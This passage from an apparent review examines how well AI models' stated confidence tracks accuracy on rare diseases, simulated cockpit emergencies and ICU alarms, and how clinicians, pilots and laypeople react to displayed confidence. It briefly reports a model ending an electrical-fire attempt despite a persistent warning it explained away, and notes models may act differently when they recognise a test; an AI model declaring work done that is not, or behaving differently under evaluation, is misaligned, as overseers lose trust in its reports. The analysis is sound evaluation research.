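1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.55.

The 939 ultra-rare cases cover 207 diseases, an average of 4.5 patients per disease. Because cases of the same disease are correlated, the effective sample size is smaller by a factor of 2.9, equivalent to about 322 independent cases. Using a second estimate of the correlation, 0.70, lowers this to 268.

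A clinic will also see diseases that were missing from its test cases. When Jiang and colleagues set the threshold on some diseases and tested it on others, errors exceeded the promised limit in 11 to 44% of trials, depending on the setting. When they divided the same cases at random, so that most diseases appeared in both groups, the share was 13 to 23%.

### Rare, or seldom written about?

The fall in accuracy from 40% to under 5% depends partly on a few famous diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 405 of the 1,167 less rare cases in the collection. If every disease counts equally, the small models are right on only about 10% of less rare diseases, and their accuracy on ultra-rare ones is two to six times lower instead of roughly 9 to 25 times. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases is below 5% either way, which is still a problem.

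Models may do better on neurofibromatosis because it is more common or because doctors have written more about it. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing diseases with similar numbers of published cases. Most of the difference remained, but they had only 13 matched pairs. They also cite a study of other case reports in which accuracy depended on how often the medical literature mentioned a disease rather than on how common the disease was.

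*DDx-TRACE* (2026) also found little effect of rarity. It gave models 191 brain and spine cases from a teaching collection and let them request scans one at a time. After each scan, the models listed four diagnoses with probabilities that added up to 100%. Five models, from MedGemma to Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well on cases that physicians had labelled rare as on the others.

This is weak evidence against a collapse, since 91% of the cases were rare and the physicians often disagreed about the labels. But it fits the idea that a rare disease is easier for a model if someone has published it as an instructive case. The models' probabilities were poor throughout. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4 put about 41% of its final probability on diagnoses that were neither right nor reasonable alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 44% and MedGemma 27B about 63%. Gemini 3 Flash did best with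 23%, but it also marked the answers.

Leaked information makes the comparison program's accuracy uncertain. For 61% of the ultra-rare cases, the paper that described the patient was also a source for the disease's profile. Before any correction, the program was right on 49.4% of ultra-rare cases. Removing findings that only the patient's own paper supported gives the 25.6% figure, and removing every finding that paper mentions, even if other sources confirm it, gives 5.2%. On 243 patients from three independent collections, the program was right on 23%, ranging from 0% in one collection to 54% in another.

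The language models may also have had an advantage, because their training text probably included many of the same case reports. Jiang and colleagues didn't correct for this, so accuracy on new patients could be even lower.

### Patients without a diagnosis yet

Specialists compiled the findings in these records after they knew the diagnosis. A doctor who is still looking for it has a shorter and vaguer list. To imitate this, Jiang and colleagues removed the most informative 30% of each patient's findings. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning, then fell from 18.6% to 5.6% on the ultra-rare cases. Even under a more lenient marking rule, it was right only 21.5% of the time in the tenth of cases where it was most confident. The test was deliberately harsh, but a missing blood result or an overlooked sign can have the same effect.

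*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* contrasts models' strong exam results with their much less impressive recommendations for real emergency room visits in a large study. Clinical information can be incomplete, but extra information can also mislead models. In one of Shin and colleagues' examples, a model given the patient's age, 87, described a rib fracture that the radiology report didn't confirm.

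Boie, Omar, Han, Shin, Jiang and their colleagues all used exam questions, quizzes or existing records. None of them recorded a model's stated confidence before a patient's diagnosis was known and then checked the model's answer against the final diagnosis. A hospital that already uses an assistant could do this, at least for common diseases.

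## Simulated emergencies, alarms and certification

A hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but engine fires are too rare for an airline to judge a model's advice that way. Engineers therefore rehearse emergencies in simulators. They can also give a model a narrower task that has enough real cases for a proper test, and certify it only for that task.

### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

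*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated cockpit that a language model can operate. The model plays the pilot who monitors the instruments and works the switches, while an imaginary captain flies the aircraft. The model can read the oil pressure and turn on a fuel pump, but it can't directly check or change some facts, such as whether the engine is on fire. A fire goes out only after the model has set the controls as the aircraft's handbook requires.

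The 73 tasks come from 12 emergency procedures for two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The emergencies include engine failures, electrical fires and landing gear that won't extend. The simulator provides neither the handbook procedures nor a checklist, so the model has to work from memory. An attempt succeeds only if everything ends in the required state and the model never breaks a safety rule. Opening the cabin vents while a fire is still burning, for example, fails the attempt even if the model corrects the mistake later.

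Twelve models tried each task three times, for 219 attempts per model. Some goals are critical, meaning that the procedure fails if they are not met. The last column combines successful attempts with those that met every critical goal but missed a non-critical one, so it slightly understates the true figure.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks with three successes | All critical goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
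| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 88% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 85% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 82% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 59% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 68% |
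| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 61% |

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and the test included none from Anthropic. The strict safety rule made little difference to the scores. Only 20 of the 1,604 failed attempts completed the task but failed solely because of a violation.

Six of the models also answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions about aviation. They got between 74% and 89% right, but succeeded in only 12% to 59% of their attempts in the cockpit. Qwen3.5-397B did about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the questions but succeeded less than half as often in the cockpit. A company that checked a model's confidence on aviation questions would therefore learn little about its confidence in an emergency procedure.

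Even a check on engine fires could mislead, because GPT-5.6 Sol handled the Cessna's engine fire correctly in all six attempts but the Piper's in only one of twelve. Yuan and colleagues read the reasoning of four other models, and three of them made the same mistake on the Piper. These three, each from a different company, closed the cowl flap, which controls the flow of cooling air around the engine, to starve the fire of oxygen, but the handbook requires the flap to be open. They gave this reason in 29 of their 36 attempts, so a crew that asked all three would probably have seen them agree on the wrong action.

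Among the four models, the stronger ones made far fewer unexplained slips, such as leaving out a step, but about as many mistakes for which they gave a reason. This resembles the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found in larger models. An assistant that seldom slips may therefore still be confidently wrong about a particular aircraft.

### Adding confidence to the simulator

AeroCopilotBench doesn't record stated confidence. The closest thing is the model's decision to end an attempt, which it is instructed to do only after completing every step. In one attempt to handle an electrical fire, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the standby battery connected, so the fire kept burning. It checked the warning display five more times and saw the fire warning each time, but decided that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things". It then opened the vents, restored the power and ended the attempt.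 A stated confidence would have shown whether the model had any doubt at that point.

Testers could ask the model for a probability before its first action and again before the end, then compare both answers with the result. They would have to specify what the probability refers to. If GPT-5.6 Sol always said it was 95% sure, that figure would be close to its success rate on the critical goals but more than 20 points above its success rate on the whole procedure. A crew would probably want separate probabilities for whether the fire is out, whether anything remains to be done and whether any step was unsafe.

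The test would also need situations where the model should decline to act. Every task in AeroCopilotBench has a safe solution, and the instructions forbid the model to ask the captain questions. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalize a model that is always willing to act, though in a real cockpit the model should sometimes leave the problem to the captain. Testers could include tasks with a missing instrument reading or no adequate procedure, and score whether the model's confidence falls.

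The 219 attempts per model provide less information than 219 independent attempts would, because attempts at the same procedure tend to succeed or fail together. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates on the 12 procedures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.34. With an average of 18 attempts per procedure, the formula from the previous section divides the sample size by 1 + 17 × 0.34, or about 6.8. That leaves the equivalent of about 32 independent attempts for judging how the model would do on a new procedure. This is enough to detect a model that states 95% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, but far too few to measure calibration at every level of confidence.

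### Silencing alarms within an error limit

Intensive care monitors produce so many false alarms that staff can't attend to them all. In a public dataset of 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, 71% are false. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, trained a neural network to help silence some of the false ones. The network, which is not a language model, reads the heart and pulse signals and estimates the probability that each alarm is genuine. A rule then keeps the alarm, silences it or refers it for review.

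Syed and Yasaei wanted to guarantee, with 95% statistical confidence, that no more than a chosen share of the silenced alarms were genuine. They tried many thresholds on alarms that experts had already judged. For each threshold, they counted the silenced alarms and how many of those were genuine, then calculated the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced those counts. They accepted a threshold only if this rate was below the chosen limit.

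Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each has to pass a stricter test. For a limit of 5%, a single threshold needs 59 silenced alarms with no genuine one among them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 885 candidates, the power of 0.95 must fall below 0.05/885, which takes 191 alarms. When Syed and Yasaei chose the highest threshold that met the 5% limit on the judged alarms, without the stricter test, it broke the limit on new alarms in 10 of 15 trials.

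They ran the experiment twice, once with their own division of the data into training and test alarms (15 trained networks) and once with the published division (three networks). The table shows their estimates of how many judged alarms each limit requires before every network passes. They tested sets of up to 8,000 judged alarms.

| Limit on genuine alarms among those silenced | Own division, 59 candidates | Own division, 885 candidates | Published division, 59 candidates | Published division, 885 candidates |
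|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 800 |
| 2% | over 8,000 | over 8,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | never | over 8,000 | over 8,000 | over 8,000 |

The published division needs fewer alarms partly because only three networks have to pass instead of 15. The network was also more accurate on that division. In the worst of its three runs with a 5% limit, it silenced 256 of 345 false alarms and 3 of 137 genuine ones.

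### Limits that more data can't reach

Whether more data helps depends on the true error rate among the silenced alarms. Suppose the limit is 1% and there is only one threshold to test. If 0.5% of the silenced alarms are genuine, a sample of about 1,200 silenced alarms is enough to show that the rate is below 1%. If 0.8% are genuine, it takes about 7,000, because the rate is closer to the limit. If 1.2% are genuine, a larger sample only makes it clearer that the system exceeds the limit.

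Syed and Yasaei call a limit *sample-limited* if the observed error rate meets it but the sample is too small to prove it, and *model-limited* if the observed rate is already too high. The limit marked "never" in the table is model-limited, since more than 1% of the silenced alarms were genuine even at the smallest useful amount of silencing. Only a better network, or one with better input signals, could meet it. A hospital should find out which kind of limit it faces before it pays experts to judge thousands more cases.

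The guarantee is also easy to misread. It limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, but a clinician might care more about the share of genuine alarms that the system silences. In one set of trials, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increased the share of genuine alarms silenced from 2.4% to 16%, because the system silenced many more alarms overall.

The guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, but many come from the same recording. It also holds only on average. About 6% of the alarms had no usable pulse signal. In the trials with a 5% limit, 7.5% of the silenced alarms in this group were genuine (16 of 213), compared with 2.9% of those with complete signals. The network also scored signal quality, and its scores were lower for this group, but using them to decide which alarms to silence didn't improve the results.

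This method uses only the order of the probabilities, so a hospital could apply it to a language model's stated confidence on a common task, even if the numbers are badly calibrated. But even a 10% limit required at least 500 judged cases, and a clinician treating a very rare disease may have only one.

### What aviation authorities ask for

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to build systems that indicate a confidence level for their output. This level has to be "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty". The system should also monitor whether the level stays within specified bounds, and whether its inputs resemble the conditions for which the developer has established its performance. Crews should have procedures for when either check fails.

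A language model doesn't meet this requirement just by writing "95% sure". Someone would have to measure how often such answers are right under the conditions in which a crew would use them. EASA treats confidence as a function that the developer has to design and test. The developer also needs evidence that the system does its job, and high confidence doesn't count as part of that evidence.

The 2024 guidance doesn't yet apply to large language models. A draft of the next edition, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still listed language models among the "emerging technologies" up for discussion. The paper suggests that authorities ask whether a developer's evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also proposes that AI tools used by aviation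 organisations may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output, which a crew with two conflicting checklists and a few minutes to spare can't do.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) takes a similar position. Its notice treats AI like any other system, so an AI's output needs enough evidence of the right type. This is hard to provide for a trained network. The standards body SAE International (2025) explained at a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement, which they can't do directly with a machine-learned design.

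The systems closest to approval have much narrower tasks than advising a crew. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn of a possible runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. In 2022 the FAA published a report on a neural network that helps an aircraft land by estimating its position from camera images. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) says that the network also estimated its own uncertainty and that the report evaluated its performance empirically. Engineers can check such a system on thousands of landings because they can measure the aircraft's true position, but they have no comparable measurement for advice about a double failure.

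### A medical assistant for space crews

A crew on its way to Mars may have no doctor on board and can't hold a normal conversation with one on Earth. NASA and Google have developed a medical assistant for this situation, and Google Cloud describes the assistant as a proof of concept. CDO Magazine's *NASA and Google Test AI-Powered Medical Assistant for Deep Space Missions* (August 2025) reported on tests of it.

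Three doctors, one of them an astronaut, assessed the assistant's questions, reasoning, diagnosis and proposed treatment in three simulated cases. According to ITC.ua, it scored 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for pain in the side. Because there was only one case per complaint, these percentages are better understood as marks for quality than as the share of patients it would diagnose correctly. Even three perfect results would have been compatible with an error rate of 63%.

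All three complaints are also common on Earth. NASA plans to teach the assistant about problems specific to space, such as the effects of weightlessness on the body, but few people have ever had them, so there will be few real cases to test it on. The published scores also don't show whether the assistant's stated confidence would be accurate. To find out, NASA would need many more simulated patients, including some with illnesses the assistant can't identify from the information available.

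### Rehearsed and unforeseen emergencies

Simulators are most useful for emergencies that are rare but well understood. Very few pilots have an engine fire, but an aircraft's handbook describes one, and testers can create hundreds of versions with different instrument readings and descriptions. They can then count how often the model is right about engine fires on that aircraft when it states 95% confidence.

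A simulator can also show what would have happened if a crew had chosen differently. In a simulator like AeroCopilotBench, the same actions always have the same result, so testers can return to the moment of the decision and try the other checklist. They could then check the model's confidence in each option against the result.

But a simulated emergency contains only what its designers put into it. In AeroCopilotBench, an electrical fire always goes out once the right controls are set, whereas a real one might not. The benchmark also uses the handbook to define mistakes. Some models failed because they left the cabin heat off as a precaution after an electrical fire, when the procedure requires turning it back on. Penalising this makes sense when the procedure fits the situation. But a crew might need this kind of general reasoning in a double failure that no procedure covers, and the test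 gives no credit for it.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, and a cockpit with a command for submitting the attempt is an obvious clue. A model might become more careful than usual or more willing to guess, and its stated confidence could change too. Testers can make the simulation more realistic, but it's hard to prove that a model hasn't noticed it's being tested. Yuan and colleagues also plan to release their tasks, so a test of confidence would need some tasks that stay private.

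The crew's hydraulic and airspeed failures are each familiar, but nobody may have thought of them happening together. Valentin describes the general problem, in which a model has seen feature A with A, A with B, and B with A, but never B with B, and it isn't clear whether the new combination should count as unfamiliar. Valentin suggests leaving random combinations out of the training data and using them as a test. Similarly, testers who can't control a commercial model's training could correct its confidence using single failures only, then check whether the corrected numbers are still accurate for pairs.

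The six procedures for each aircraft in AeroCopilotBench make 15 pairs, while a simulator with 100 possible failures would have 4,950. A computer could choose pairs that no designer had considered. If the model's confidence matched its accuracy on a large random sample of them, a crew facing an untested pair would have reason to trust it. Scoring the answers would be the difficult part, because the handbook has no procedure for most pairs. The simulator would need to model the aircraft's physics well enough to show whether the aircraft lands safely, instead of checking switches against a list.

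None of this helps with an emergency whose causes are missing from the simulator, such as a fault in a part that its designers assumed couldn't fail. No test can show how often the model is right in such an emergency, so the most useful response would be a warning that the situation is unfamiliar. The input monitoring that EASA asks for might provide that warning, but a monitor that checks each instrument separately could miss an emergency in which every reading is normal and only the combination is new.

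## Experiments on people who see the model's confidence

Even well-calibrated confidence is of little use if the people who see it still follow wrong answers or reject right ones. Researchers test whether this happens by asking questions with known answers and comparing the decisions people make with and without seeing the model's confidence. Most of these experiments recruited laypeople online. The experiments with physicians or pilots were smaller, and few of them showed participants the model's confidence.

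### An answer with and without its confidence

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. Laypeople answered yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning and stated how likely they were to be right. One group could then revise both the answer and the probability without help, another could do so after seeing a language model's answer, and a third after seeing the answer and the model's stated confidence. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, all released in 2024.

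Without advice, people were overconfident by only about 4 percentage points. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, and also seeing the model's confidence did not significantly change this gain. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence.

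People who were unsure to begin with accounted for these changes. Those with above-median confidence hardly moved.

| Change for people with below-median confidence | Answer only | Answer and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +8.6 points | +11.9 points |
| Overconfidence | +7.0 points | +14.1 points |

This experiment shows how overconfident numbers affect people, and calibrated numbers might work better. When the three models stated 100% confidence, they were right only 80% to 86% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for each 10-point drop in stated confidence, so an answer given with 90% confidence would be right only 55% to 61% of the time. People in a similar sample got 66% right without help, so it isn't surprising that answers with a stated confidence between 80% and 90% didn't make people more accurate. Those answers still made people more overconfident.

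The advice also helped because people and models were unsure about different questions. The correlation between average human and model confidence was only 0.082. A crew can't count on this difference, because a double failure that confuses the crew may be just as hard for the model.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found the opposite effect on people's own confidence. Their 192 participants, who had a university degree but no medical job, judged eight difficult medical answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could follow links or search the web. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw a red bar showing the model's stated uncertainty. Those who saw the bar were slightly less confident in their own answers, at 4.09 on a five-point scale compared with 4.25 for those who didn't. Perhaps a red bar labelled as uncertainty makes people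 more cautious than the same information presented as confidence.

The bar didn't improve people's decisions. Their accuracy was 62% with it and 66% without it. With the bar, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers instead of 52%, and 77% of the right ones instead of 83%. These differences could be due to chance, but people did worse with the bar on all three measures.

More detailed displays caused other problems. Highlighting individual words by their token probability made people agree with the model more often. Showing a separate uncertainty for each step of the reasoning made people less likely to open links or search the web, although it was meant to encourage checking.

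### What readers take from an explanation

Assistants usually explain their answers without giving a numerical confidence, so readers have to guess the model's confidence from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 laypeople to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate how likely the answer was to be right. The table compares how well these estimates and the model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

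| Model | Token probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information that their explanations didn't convey. Readers relied partly on length, trusting long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a hedged answer with no explanation, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors.

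Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the token probability. Readers trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. To simulate an honest assistant, the researchers kept only readers' estimates for explanations whose wording matched the token probability. In this subset, the estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

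But the participants' own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who learn that an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one. A clinician with a doubtful diagnosis can order another test, but a crew with two conflicting checklists may have nothing else to consult.

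### Accuracy on similar past cases

An assistant could report how often it was right on similar cases instead of stating a confidence. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 laypeople, who guessed from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000. Advice came from a *random forest*, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, which was right 80% of the time.

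| What people saw | Right |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 78.0% |
| Profile and prediction | 79.0% |
| The same, and that the adviser is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The same as the second row, and a confidence score for the prediction | 82.5% |
| The same as the second row, and the adviser's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an adviser. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, applies the results to physicians. Its abstract recommends showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases and describes this as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this, because the confidence score helped at least as much and both displays made people more likely to follow confident errors.

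The experiment included eight wrong predictions. The displays correctly signalled doubt about four of them and misleadingly signalled high reliability for the other four. The table shows the factor by which each display changed the odds that people followed a wrong prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone.

| Display | Errors where it signalled doubt | Errors where it signalled reliability |
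|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | × 0.61 | × 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | × 0.55 | × 1.9 |

Showing accuracy on similar people worked slightly better in both columns, but neither difference from the other display was statistically significant. People evidently used both kinds of information, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Whether a display helps overall therefore depends on how many of the adviser's errors it flags.

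Measuring a model's accuracy on similar cases requires enough past cases, which rare situations lack. Behzad and colleagues used a decision tree with 517 nodes to sort people into groups. If every split has two branches, that makes 259 groups, averaging about 760 people each in their dataset of 196,665. The clinician's rare disease may have one earlier case, and the crew's double failure none. An assistant could instead show its accuracy across all emergencies, but that resembles the overall accuracy figure, which didn't significantly improve decisions. The participants also had ten practice rounds and learned after every decision whether they had been right. A crew can't use this kind of practice and feedback to learn how far to trust a display during a double failure.

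### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

News reports in July 2026 said that AI advice had cut the share of people willing to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3%, a figure from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments, 3,132 laypeople answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. None of the experiments showed participants a statement of the model's confidence.

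In *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Constantin (2026) reported that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These numbers come from different samples. The "I don't know" figures are from an experiment that didn't ask about confidence, the accuracy figures pool several experiments, and the confidence figures are from another experiment, in which "I don't know" answers fell only from 17% to 1%. Still, the drop in these answers was large in all five experiments, and it was just as large when the advice appeared unrequested.

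In the first two experiments, people lost no money for a wrong guess, so they had little reason to decline to answer. In later ones, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know". The results below are from the experiment that repeated these terms before every question and let people choose whether to ask for advice.

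| With payment for accuracy | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 32% | 76% |
| Average result per question | −0.5 cents | −6 cents |

People with access to the AI would have done better by declining every question. But compared with no payment, the stakes made them ask for advice less often and get more answers right, so they could resist the advice to some extent.

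Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments reveal little about how people treat an adviser that is usually right. But the experiments do fit the case of a clinician whose assistant is reliable on common diseases and nearly always wrong on a particular rare one. For that clinician, "I don't know" is often the most useful conclusion, because it leads to a referral or another test.

### Physicians who saw citations

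Experts can compare advice with their own knowledge, so they might resist errors better than laypeople do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw an answer and its cited sources from an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own answer.

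The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with the assistant's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. No group reconsidered without help, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. The physicians could also have gained more from the assistant, which alone was right about 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions that three physicians rated.

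How they used the advice depended strongly on whether they thought at least one source supported it.

| | No source seemed supportive | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: adopted the right answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept the right answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

These figures don't prove that supportive citations caused the difference. The physicians themselves judged whether the citations were supportive, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously. The bottom row is also based on only 48 decisions.

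The physicians' trust in supported answers was reasonable, since the assistant was right on 93% of questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others. The same habit could do harm on rare cases. Take the disagreements in which either the physician or the assistant is right and a source seems to support the assistant. If the assistant is right in a share *x* of them, the physicians' rates of switching imply that its advice helps on balance only when

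0.77*x* > 0.65(1 − *x*), or *x* > 46%.

In this study *x* was 84% (121 of 144). It could easily be below 46% on ultra-rare diseases, where most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested were right less than 8% of the time. Physicians who kept the same habits would then lose more right answers than they gained.

Chanda and colleagues didn't show confidence numbers, but high stated confidence is like a supportive citation in that both usually accompany right answers. People learn to trust them, and may then trust them when the answer is wrong. A physician can read a cited source and notice that it concerns a different disease, but "95% sure" gives the physician nothing to check.

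### Clinicians who saw a confidence score

Few experiments have shown clinicians how confident an AI was. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians judged skin images with help from an image classifier that explained its diagnosis and displayed its confidence. Their average trust in a diagnosis was almost the same when the classifier's confidence was high (6.95) as when it was low (6.96). It was much higher when they agreed with the classifier (7.55) than when they disagreed (4.80).

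However, clinicians' trust ratings do not always match what they do. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in some AI advice than in a standard scoring rule, but were more likely to agree with the AI. The same paper cites a small study in which radiologists' trust in a program depended mainly on how certain its prediction was, the opposite of the melanoma result.

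In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) showed 32 physicians a computed probability of survival for critically ill patients. That probability forecasts the patient's outcome but doesn't measure how likely the forecast is to be accurate for a patient unlike those in the program's data.

Some experts hardly respond to advice. When the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* had been wrong and the advice was right, they adopted it only 10% of the time, compared with 64% for the physicians in the citation experiment. When the advice was wrong, the dermatologists kept 86% of their right answers. A confidence score could help such a group only if it made them more willing to take advice.

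Asking physicians to assess an AI's reliability may not improve their diagnoses. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten Japanese physicians had to judge whether an AI's suggestions were right, and ten others did not. The first group's judgements were correct 61.5% of the time. They got 41.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

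AI advice can make experts more confident in themselves, as it did with laypeople. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnosis, on a seven-point scale, when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians were also more confident in their own estimates after seeing a model's predictions.

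### Pilots choosing where to divert

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied 32 professional pilots in a simulated Airbus A320. Each pilot faced an engine failure, a passenger with a suspected heart attack and the closure of the destination airport, and had to choose where to land. Some pilots used software that recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. Others used software that gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. The rest had both kinds of help or neither.

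The pilots decided faster when they had both. Continuous support also helped them consider facts that the software didn't take into account. The airport closure scenario tested this, because the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative to Hamburg, without allowing for the other aircraft that would divert there. In that scenario, 31 of the 32 pilots looked at airports of their own choosing instead of working only from the software's list.

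The software didn't display a confidence score. If it had calculated one from the runway, weather and fuel data, Hanover would probably have scored highly, and the score wouldn't have reflected the traffic problem either. Pilots who already have the surrounding airports in mind are better able to notice such an omission than pilots who start from a recommendation.

Zhang and colleagues write that in earlier studies, showing a model's confidence repeatedly led people to rely on the model more appropriately, but that this requires well-calibrated scores. They note that nearly all the experiments on AI recommendations used simple tasks and laypeople. An exception is McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment, in which pilots used a decision aid that continuously updated the confidence it displayed. Behzad and colleagues cite it, along with a study of automated driving, as evidence that showing confidence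 in a form other than a probability can help people calibrate their trust.

### Few rare events and little time pressure

The experiments reproduce very little of an emergency. Quiz questions and income profiles are neither urgent nor dangerous. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) recruited doctors, but only 20 for each condition, and paid them two dollars plus 10 cents for each correct decision. Zhang and colleagues came closest with the engine failure and the heart attack, though pilots prepare for both.

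Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident. Neither time pressure nor payment for accuracy eliminated the effect. It is unknown whether the same holds for trained crews.

Long experience with a reliable assistant may matter even more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that 10 of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, and that in some studies trust fell sharply after people saw the AI make mistakes. A pilot might use an assistant for years and find that "95% sure" is right about 95% of the time, then meet the first serious exception during a double failure. An experiment could imitate this with many routine problems followed by one unfamiliar emergency in which the model is confidently wrong. But each pilot could take part only once, because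 anyone who had seen the model fail would be wary the next time, so 32 pilots would provide only 32 observations of how pilots respond to the emergency.

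## Decision analysis: what an unchecked number can change

Decision analysis, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, deals with how people should react to a model's confidence rather than how they do. It is useful even when nobody has checked the model's calibration on similar cases, because the right choice also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### How sure is sure enough?

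Suppose the clinician has to decide whether to treat the patient for the rare disease. Compared with the right choice, treating a patient who doesn't have the disease costs *W*, and leaving a patient who has it untreated costs *M*. If the probability of the disease is *p*, treating costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average and not treating costs *pM*. Treating is the better choice when *p* is above

*W*/(*W* + *M*).

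If a wrong treatment is nine times as bad as a missed disease, the threshold for treating is a 90% probability of disease. Pauker and Kassirer introduced this *action threshold* to medicine in 1975. The threshold varies widely between treatments. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because the disease can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

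Such harms are hard to put into numbers. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, therefore start from the probability and calculate how bad a missed disease would have to be, relative to a wrong treatment, to justify treating. At 20%, treatment is justified only if a missed disease is at least four times as bad as a wrong treatment. At 95%, it is justified even if a wrong treatment is up to 19 times as bad as a missed disease. At 44%, it is justified only if a missed disease is the worse mistake.

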